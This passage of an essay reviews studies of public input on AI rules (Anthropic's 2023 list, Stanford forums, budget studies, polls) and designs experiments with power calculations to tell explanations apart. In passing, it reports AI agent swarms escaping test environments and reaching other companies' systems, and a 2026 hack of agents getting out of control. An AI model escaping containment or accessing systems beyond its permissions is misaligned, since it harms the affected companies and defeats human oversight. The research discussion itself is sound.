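It is harder to tell what people would ask for on catastrophic risk, because organizers who ask about AI safety usually supply the options. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget. The researchers set four priorities for each topic, and the shares had to add up to 100%. For privacy, the four were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

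Unlike the 2023 votes, a budget makes participants choose between priorities. Raising one from 10% to 40% means taking 30 points from the others. Budget shares don't exactly measure importance, because an important priority may be cheap to fund. Participants also couldn't fund a priority that wasn't on the list.

Anthis and colleagues were mainly testing a method of consultation in which an AI agent interviews a person, then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. The researchers suggest that such agents could let people contribute on technical topics that would otherwise require training. Using them this way would also make it harder to distinguish what people raise themselves from what they accept. If someone tells their agent that AI shouldn't take over, and the agent proposes a rule against resisting shutdown, the rule came from the model, though it is based on the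 person's aim.

Such agents can also distort how much weight each person gets. In tests with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative pulled the group's budget closer to the preferences of the person they represented. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Most human participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, although they rated the agents above having a single AI collect their views and write the policy.

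The same paper reports 1,000 open-ended discussions of rules for swarms of AI agents, but no member of the public took part. AI agents represented imaginary Americans whose life stories a language model had written. The discussions produced proposals to require human approval for high-stakes actions, to penalize agents that cause harm, and to adapt the legal protections for whistleblowers. Anthis and colleagues say they didn't intend the simulations as accurate forecasts of human behavior, so the proposals are evidence of what language models, rather than the public, suggest about swarms.

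The simulation's imaginary participants were so easily satisfied with written policy statements that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers switched to budgets to get persistent disagreement. Real people are harder to please, but they too agreed with most of the statements in 2023. Support for a sensible-sounding safety rule is therefore weak evidence that people would put it ahead of anything else.

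When the question is about governing AI, people ask for institutions. *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the report on a consultation for the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, describes strong support for a report card on AI companies' commitments and for clear oversight thresholds, neither of which is a rule about how a model should behave. This fits the explanation that people see large-scale dangers as a matter for the law. But the consultation drew on experts as well as citizens, and an idea as specialized as oversight thresholds may well have come from the experts.

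Just Capital, which studies what the public expects of companies, collects several of its recent American polls in *36% of Recent Grads Would Use AI-Freed Time to Build Something*. They point to broad concern about AI. In July 2026 the public, institutional investors and corporate leaders were all more concerned about safety and security than about American competitiveness. In August a large majority of AI users supported slowing AI development. The heaviest users supported it most strongly, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people less cautious.

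Support for a slowdown was much lower in Anthropic's 2025 survey, but those respondents came from the general public and could pick only three measures. Opinion may also have shifted since. The word "safety" is as vague in Just Capital's polls as in Anthropic's survey.

A citizens' assembly could give people weeks to learn about catastrophic risks and let them write their own recommendations. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Her essay, published in September 2026, is only a proposal, so there are no recommendations to examine. An assembly on the pace of development could also finish its work without discussing how a model should behave.

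### Whom to blame, and whom to obey

There seems to be no published study of whom people think an AI should obey when a business, a user and the AI company want different things. Research on advertising or customer service may include one described in different terms. The closest surveys are about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

YouGov asked over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. A majority (54%) blamed the company, 26% blamed the chatbot's developer, and 3% blamed the customer. In the Global Dialogues round, most people held AI's builders primarily accountable for it, rather than users or regulators. Just Capital found that the public holds AI developers and the businesses that deploy AI nearly equally responsible for its safety.

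These results conflict less than they seem to. YouGov asked about wrong answers from a company's chatbot, while Just Capital asked about safety in general. The Collective Intelligence Project's summary doesn't mention the deploying business as a separate choice, and "builders" could include a business that builds a product on someone else's model. People can clearly tell the business from the developer when a pollster names both, and that distinction is most of the background an operator rule requires.

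But whom people blame for an AI's mistake is a poor guide to whom they think it should obey. If a bank's assistant quotes a customer the wrong interest rate, two people might both tell YouGov that they blame the bank. One might think the bank should have the final say over its assistant, since it has to answer for the mistakes, while the other might want the AI company to overrule the bank.

Another line of research concerns the AI company's own authority. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) examines public opinion on AI moderation in Germany and the United States. It treats how much control developers should exert over a model's outputs, and for what purposes, as a key source of disagreement. In OpenAI's ranking, that question concerns the top level, not the bank's place in the middle. A person could accept strict limits from the AI company while resenting every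 further restriction a business adds.

People do write rules with something like levels of authority. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* said that an AI shouldn't use aggressive language "unless expressly requested", or shouldn't sound human "unless otherwise asked". OpenAI would call these defaults that a user can change. Other respondents described things an AI should never do, such as recommend anything underhanded, unfair or illegal, and a few noticed that what a user wants may differ from the "greater good". Without technical vocabulary, these respondents separated adjustable rules from fixed ones and the user's interests from everyone else's, but none of these examples mentions the business deploying the AI.

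One of the fixed rules was that an AI "should never refuse to discuss a certain topic". Read literally, it would require the bank's assistant to tell a bedtime story if asked. Yet most American participants in Meta's 2023 forum wanted a task-based chatbot to keep to its task. The person who wrote the rule may have been thinking of political censorship and may be happy to make an exception for a bank.

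The bedtime story is also an easy case, because the customer loses nothing important. A harder case would be a shop that tells its assistant to recommend the more expensive of two equivalent kettles because the manufacturer paid for the placement. If a customer asked which kettle was better value, many people who side with the bank would presumably side with the customer. Meta's result therefore isn't evidence of general support for putting businesses above users, and the accounts remain almost untested on this kind of provision.

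### What else changed along with the question

The exercises on agents differ from the 2023 exercise in much more than their subject.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Information given | Form of the published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP's public list, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | Seed statements | Rules that participants wrote and voted on |
| Meta's forum, October 2024, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Nearly 900 people in five countries | Personalized agents and how they interact | Deliberation | Support for options |
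| Global Dialogues, sixth round, Collective Intelligence Project | Over 1,000 people in several world regions | Trust in agents, and trade-offs | No briefing mentioned | Mostly shares choosing an answer |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | 503 people in the United States and India | Uses of agents, and safeguards | Vetted briefing, experts and discussion | Summary of views, without percentages |
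| Budget study, 2026, Anthis and colleagues | 746 people | AI safety priorities | Interviews and discussion with AI agents | Judgments of each process and changes in policy views |

Suppose an American participant wrote nothing about purchases in 2023, and an Indian participant favored requiring approval before payment in 2025. The question was different, but so were the country, year, briefing and form of the answer. Two years of news about AI could have produced the difference even if the organizers had asked the same question.

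Global Dialogues helps rule out one of these explanations. If unbriefed people also prefer agents that ask first, the forum's briefing can't be the only reason its participants wanted approval. The year is harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody asked a comparable sample about agents in 2023. People asked then might have been just as cautious, or might have mostly answered "don't know".

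The most serious difference is that participants in 2023 had to come up with a rule, whereas those in the later exercises mostly reacted to one. Hardly anyone who reads "the agent asks for your approval before it pays" will object. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that the public would accept an approval rule, but little evidence about whether a thousand people would write one if they were asked about agents and given an empty text box.

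Global Dialogues could in principle provide some of that evidence. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, it runs on Remesh, an online platform for large group discussions where people can answer in their own words. The Collective Intelligence Project's summary doesn't separate what participants wrote from what they selected, so it isn't clear whether a participant wrote "make it easy to undo mistakes" or selected it from the options provided.

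### After the incidents of 2026

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people outside the field a concrete example of AI agents getting out of control. It and similar incidents have already changed what some researchers ask about. Anthis and colleagues chose swarms as their test subject because swarms had escaped test environments and gained access to other companies' internal systems. It is much harder to establish whether ordinary people now bring up such dangers more often.

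Just Capital's monthly National AI Monitor is one of the few recent sources with answers in people's own words. For its second edition, The Harris Poll surveyed 1,010 American adults from September 30 to October 2, 2026. Those with negative experiences mostly cited environmental damage, distrust and job loss. One woman said of AI, "I don't think it can be controlled." Just Capital filed her answer under distrust and has no separate theme for escaping agents.

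The questions may explain that. Just Capital asked respondents about AI's overall effect on them so far, then about its effect on workers, customers, communities, the environment and shareholders, and followed each question with "why". A question on the environment will naturally draw complaints about water and electricity. The only question about where AI is heading had no "why" after it, although respondents would most likely have raised a fear of AI escaping control there.

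Both editions also came out after the July hack, so there is no earlier one to compare them with, and the scores barely moved between August and September. Pew's answers from June 2025 can't serve as a baseline because they came from a different question. Just Capital's separate quarterly survey, which goes back to the fall of 2025, has found a steady emphasis on safety and security throughout. The hack therefore probably didn't create the public's concern about safety, but those surveys don't show whether more people now think of agents when they hear the word "safety".

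The next Industry-Wide Forum might show whether the hack has made people more reluctant to let agents act alone. The first forum took place eight months before the hack, so the organizers could repeat its questions and compare the answers. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that the 2026 forum would include more companies and cover more subjects. If new subjects replace the earlier questions, a change in the answers will again be hard to interpret. In late August 2026, the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* still listed only the 2025 forum, and no results from a second one seem to have appeared since.

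## Studies that could tell the explanations apart

To test the three explanations, researchers would have to vary the question separately from what people know about AI. The table shows what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts about a rule missing from the 2023 list, such as one requiring an AI to ask before it spends a user's money. In the baseline condition, people get a chatbot prompt and no briefing on AI, and all three explanations predict that few would mention such a rule on their own.

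| What changes | Measure | Priorities account | Expertise account | Prompt account | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Spontaneous mention | Low | Low | High | Priorities and expertise |
| Prompt only | Endorsement | High | Low | High | Priorities and prompt |
| Prompt only | "Pass" votes | Few | Many | Few | Priorities and prompt |
| Prompt only | Share of points | Low | Low | High | Priorities and expertise |
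| Briefing only | Spontaneous mention | Low | High | Low | Priorities and prompt |
| Briefing only | Endorsement | High | High | High | All three |
| Briefing only | "Pass" votes | Few | Few | Few | All three |
| Briefing only | Share of points | Low | High | High | Expertise and prompt |
| Both | Spontaneous mention | Low | High | High | Expertise and prompt |
| Both | Endorsement | High | High | High | All three |
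| Both | "Pass" votes | Few | Few | Few | All three |
| Both | Share of points | Low | High | High | Expertise and prompt |

For the last measure, people divide a fixed number of points among several rules. "High" means at least an equal share of the points.

If a study changes both the prompt and the briefing, the expertise and prompt explanations predict the same result on every measure. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab changed both in its November 2025 forum on agents, so even a full set of percentages from that forum couldn't show whether the new question or the new knowledge led people to want approval before an agent acts.

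Endorsement is the least useful measure, because all three accounts predict that people will agree with a sensible rule once they understand it. The number of points people give the rule after a briefing is more useful, because only the priorities account predicts that it will be low.

More than one explanation may be right, so results will probably fall between these patterns. People may also care about a danger but want the law to deal with it. Researchers could check this by asking people whether each rule belongs in a law, in a company's policies or in the AI's own instructions.

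### The core experiment

The simplest design has four groups, with participants assigned at random. Half would see the invitation Anthropic used in 2023, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and half would see the same sentence with "AI Agent" in place of "AI Chatbot". Each invitation should include a one-sentence explanation, since many people would need to be told what an agent is. "An AI that can carry out tasks for you online" would work better than "An AI that can use your bank account", which would come close to suggesting the rule about spending.

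Within each half, a randomly chosen half of the participants would read a briefing explaining that AI models can use tools, that some actions are hard to reverse, and that businesses give models standing instructions. The other participants would read an equally long text on another subject, such as weather forecasting.

The readers of the second text are the control group, and their answers may shift too. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants stated their position on a seven-point scale before and after a reflection stage. The average shift was 0.42 points with AI guidance and 0.24 points in the control condition.

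Participants would then complete three steps, without being able to go back:

1. They write as many rules as they like, in their own words.
2. They rate about ten supplied rules, including some of the missing ones.
3. They divide 100 points among those ten rules.

The first step should make it easy to write several rules, since participants in 2023 averaged about one statement each. The second step should split "Pass / Unsure" into two buttons, "I don't understand this rule" and "I have no strong view". The second and third steps should use the same wording for everyone and ask about AI systems in general. Otherwise, people in the agent group might give the spending rule more points only because it suits the product they just read about.

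Each of the ten rules should also cover a different subject. If four were about accuracy, people who cared about accuracy would have to split their points among the four, and each rule would look unimportant.

Anthis and colleagues have shown that several hundred people can complete a similar task. One of their topics, AI and biological research, covered a catastrophic risk. Participants divided a budget among scientific freedom, medical innovation, tight restrictions to make bioweapons harder to create, and holding AI developers responsible when others use their AI to create such weapons. But each topic had its own budget, so nobody had to choose between preventing bioweapons and, say, protecting privacy. The core experiment would instead put a rule about weapons on the same list as rules about accuracy and politeness.

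### An example with invented results

Suppose the four groups produce the following shares of people who write a rule about an AI's actions. All the numbers are invented.

| | No AI briefing | AI briefing | Briefing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompt | 3% | 5% | +2 points |
| Agent prompt | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Prompt effect | +9 points | +15 points | |

Averaged over the two rows or columns, the prompt effect is (9 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12 percentage points, and the briefing effect is (2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5 points. The interaction is how much the briefing adds to the prompt effect:

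interaction = (20 − 5) − (12 − 3) = 6 points

These results would mostly support the prompt account, because changing only the question quadruples the mentions, while changing only the briefing raises them from 3% to 5%. The expertise account would also be partly right, since the briefing adds 8 points once people are thinking about agents.

The interaction disappears if the researchers compare ratios instead of differences. The agent prompt quadruples mentions with or without the briefing (12 ÷ 3 and 20 ÷ 5). You would expect this if a person has to meet two separate conditions, knowing the relevant facts and seeing that the subject is in scope. Researchers should choose between differences and ratios before collecting data, because here the choice determines whether they find an interaction.

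Even in the most favorable group, 80% of people don't write the rule, and the points they assign help to explain why. Suppose 88% of that group agree that an AI should ask before spending money, but they give the rule an average of 4 points out of 100, when an equal share would be 10. That would be good evidence for the priorities account, because these people were thinking about agents, had the relevant facts and mostly agreed with the rule, yet gave other rules more points on average. If they gave the rule an average of 18 points, its rarity in the free answers would need another explanation.

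The researchers should also publish the whole distribution of points, because an average of 4 could mean that everyone gave the rule 4 points, or that 8% gave it 50 and the rest gave it nothing. In the second case, a small group cares intensely about a rule that most people would trade away.

### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in mentions from 3% to 10%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. With a true difference of that size, four studies in five would find it, and with no true difference, only one study in twenty would report one. The number of people needed in each group is:

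n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.03, p₂ is 0.10 and p is their average, 0.065. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives:

n = (1.96 × 0.349 + 0.84 × 0.345)² ÷ 0.07² = 0.947 ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 193

Allowing for rounding, that is about 195 people per group, or 390 in total.

Detecting a 7-point interaction takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a 7-point difference between two groups. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the sampling error of four percentages instead of two. Each group therefore has to be about twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two, which makes about 390 people per group and 1,560 in total.

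The invented example would need more, because its interaction is only 6 points and percentages like 12% and 20% vary more from sample to sample than 3% does. Adding up p(1 − p) for the four groups gives 0.342, so:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.342 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 745 per group

That is about 3,000 people. With 1,560, researchers would have about an even chance of detecting the interaction, but they would very probably detect the average effects of the prompt and the briefing. A team with a limited budget could reasonably test for only those two effects.

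The cost is modest for an AI company. A similar reading experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, paying 1,560 people would cost about $26,000, and paying 3,000 would cost about $50,000, before platform fees.

Simulating the participants would be cheaper but is unlikely to work. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers built 498 AI agents from the survey records of real people in a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

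### Operators, catastrophic risk and experts

An agent prompt doesn't help study operator rules, because people can imagine an agent that works only for them. A third prompt could ask people to help a bank choose rules for an assistant it is building on another company's model. The prompt would mention the bank and its customers, but not a conflict between them. Testing it with and without the AI briefing would take two more groups, or about 780 more people in total at the group size above.

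After the free answers, participants in these groups would read about a conflict and write a rule for it. Half would get a harmless case, the customer who asks a banking-only assistant for a bedtime story. The other half would get a costly one, in which a customer asks for the cheapest account but the bank has told the assistant never to mention that it has another account with lower fees. Each participant would then say whether the bank, the customer or the AI company should prevail. If people side with the bank in the story case and with the customer in the fee case, they have a view on operators that a single question would not reveal.

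The studies need to list the developer and the deployer as separate answer options. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank who is responsible for a harm but offered "the developer or deployer" as one choice, so their results can't show how people divide responsibility between the two.

Frontier risk also needs its own prompt. Researchers could ask participants what rules the most powerful AI systems should follow over the next twenty years. This would widen the question much as Yeager and colleagues did in their experiments on national and world problems.

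Researchers should also give a sample of experts the original chatbot prompt without a briefing. If experts wrote the missing rules no more often than the public, technical knowledge alone would not be enough to produce them. About 195 experts and 195 members of the public would be needed to detect a difference if 10% of experts and 3% of the public wrote such rules. The expert sample should include engineers who don't work on safety, since their worries may be closer to the public's.

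None of this can recreate 2023, because experts now work with agents every day and many members of the public have read about them.

### Cheaper tests on released data

Some evidence may already be public. Huang and colleagues included the "Pass / Unsure" votes in the data they released but did not analyze them.

The published summary allows a rough estimate of the normal pass rate. Huang and colleagues calculated their measure of division twice, the second time multiplying it by the share of votes that weren't passes. The median fell from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes typically made up around 8% of votes. A pass rate of 20% on a statement with the average 139 votes would be too far above that to put down to chance.

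Researchers could compare the pass and disagree rates for the statements about AI ruling or threatening humanity with the rates for other statements. Many passes would fit the expertise account, although people also pass when they are bored. Many disagreements would mean people had a view and rejected the statement, which is closer to the priorities account. Researchers could do the same for the seed statement that AI should obey the user. If most of those who didn't agree with it chose "disagree", participants had firmer views on obedience than the final list suggests.

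The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* describes the files that Polis normally produces. In them, a vote of 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass, and a blank means the person didn't vote on that statement. The summary for each statement leaves out passes, so researchers would have to count the zeros themselves. They would also need to check which version of the data they have, because Anthropic says its illustration of the two opinion groups used raw data from before invalid participants and comments were removed.

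The standard files also include rejected statements, marked −1 in the moderation column. If the 2023 release kept them, two people could read all 852 in a few days, label any about catastrophic risk, operators or agentic actions, and count duplicates. If none of the 1,002 participants wrote about operators, probably fewer than 0.3% of similar people would do so under the same conditions.

Researchers could also use the vote history as a small experiment on the seeds. They could check whether the seed about threatening humanity was among the 30 statements a person voted on before writing anything. Because Polis chose statements partly at random, they could then compare people who saw it with others who arrived at about the same time and didn't. If those who saw it were much more likely to write about AI taking over, the seed probably gave them the idea. With so few statements on the subject,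 only a large effect would be detectable.

A different check could use OpenAI's survey data. Two people could each spend about a day labeling all 986 prompts released by Hitzig and colleagues, noting whether each prompt involves a catastrophe, a business with its own instructions, or an AI using a tool.

If no prompt involves a business's instructions, participants never had a chance to judge an operator rule, so we can't infer anything from their silence on the subject. If twenty prompts do, they should come with roughly 180 participant-written criteria, enough to see whether people noticed the conflict. The ratings would also help, because they record how strongly a person feels. But the audit can't show what people would have written about other prompts; only an experiment can.

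### Experiments that already vary the question or the briefing

Researchers have recently run parts of the core experiment, but no published study seems to have randomly varied both the prompt and the briefing and then asked people to write rules for an AI.

Hou and colleagues come closest. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned American adults to read one of five packets. Four were neutral explanations, two of large language models and two of recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each technology, one packet described it in human terms and the other avoided them. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contained articles on catastrophic risks. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 people remained in the final analysis.

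Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to most answers. But the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The finding about AI's effect on society is more reliable, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change in confidence.

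The packet was about catastrophic risk, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether reading it changed people's opinions about whether humans might lose control of AI. The group may have been too small, or people may already have had a view. Either way, researchers shouldn't assume that a single reading will shift opinion on frontier risk.

Other experiments vary how researchers describe the AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) compares reactions to a hypothetical assistant called Corion with and without autonomy. Participants rated how far Corion could do things like decide its own goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. The core experiment needs a similar check. If people in the agent group still picture an AI that only writes replies, the prompt hasn't worked, and a low rate of mentions would provide little evidence about the prompt account.

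Anthis and colleagues also varied a prompt when they had AI agents draft rules for swarms on behalf of imaginary people. In half of the 1,000 discussions, the prompt listed tools the swarm could use, such as file manipulation and web search. They added the list to get a richer set of rules, not to measure its effect. Repeating the comparison with real people would be a good test of the prompt account, since the two versions differ by only a few lines.

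Deliberative polls could separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion with one extra survey between the two. The organizers of the South Korean poll surveyed people before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and a third time after three days of deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses data from three polls on Stanford's online platform, but one of them had no control group, so the researchers could use it only to study how opinions changed during discussion.

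The budget study has a similar gap, because no participants filled in the budget twice without a discussion in between. Participants changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they discussed a topic with AI agents, and by 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. Some of that change may have occurred because people forgot what they had entered the first time.

### What could mislead the researchers

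A briefing can easily bias readers toward the rules it is supposed to explain. For example, a story about an agent that emptied a pensioner's account favors requiring approval in a way that simply stating "Agents can make payments" does not. Someone who opposes such a rule should read the briefing before it is used and point out anything that seems slanted. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of facts and examples matters more than whether the text says a model "thinks".

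Even a neutral briefing reminds people of its subject. Someone who has just read about agents may write a rule about them only because the word is fresh in their mind, which would look like an effect of knowledge. One solution is a third text that mentions agents, banks and shops without explaining how any of them work. If it produced as many new rules as the full briefing, the reminder would explain them, which would support the prompt account rather than the expertise account.

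Participants may also guess what the researchers want, since they read ten minutes of material on AI agents and are then asked to propose rules for one. Asking the same questions before and after the reading makes the purpose even more obvious. The core experiment can skip the first round of questions, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable. Researchers can also measure people's general tendency to give answers that make them look good. Anthis and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to do this were more satisfied with every process they tried.

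Errors in coding the free answers can also distort the result. "AI should always ask permission" might be about spending money, using personal data or telling jokes. If 3% of a group of 390 mention the rule, that is only about 12 people, so counting five doubtful answers as well would raise the rate to more than 4%. The coders should agree on written definitions in advance and shouldn't know which prompt or briefing a person saw. A language model can do the first pass if people check its labels, as Hou and colleagues did when they used one to label participants' writing.

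The simulated swarm discussions show how loose such matching can be. Each imaginary person named the one rule they most wanted and then looked for it in a finished policy. They found it in 90% of policies from their own group's discussion, but also in 69% of policies from discussions they had no part in, because general rules are easy to recognize as one's own.

Those discussions also raise a newer problem, participants who have a chatbot write their answers. Rules requiring human approval appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies that the AI agents produced. If a tenth of the people given an agent prompt pasted it into a chatbot, their answers could add about nine percentage points to the mention rate, as much as the whole prompt effect in the invented example. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) prevented people from pasting text into its survey or changing earlier answers. That would stop only participants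 who are unwilling to retype a chatbot's reply.

Excluding careless participants can itself introduce bias. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly. This left 95% of the people who read about recommendation systems but only 84% of those who read about language models, perhaps because the second text was harder. The groups became less comparable, since the rule probably removed more of the weaker readers from the second group. In the core experiment, the same rule could leave the AI briefing group with better readers, who might write more rules even without the briefing. Researchers should therefore report results for everyone they assigned, including those who failed the test.

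Finally, researchers need to record where each rule came from. In 2023 the organizers merged the seed "The AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else" with a participant's statement that AI should never be harmful to anyone, and readers can't tell from the combined rule which part came from whom. For future exercises, Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior, or giving them templates, categories or more specific questions. These would probably produce clearer rules, but if one category is "actions the AI may take", the rules people write under it no longer count as spontaneous mentions.
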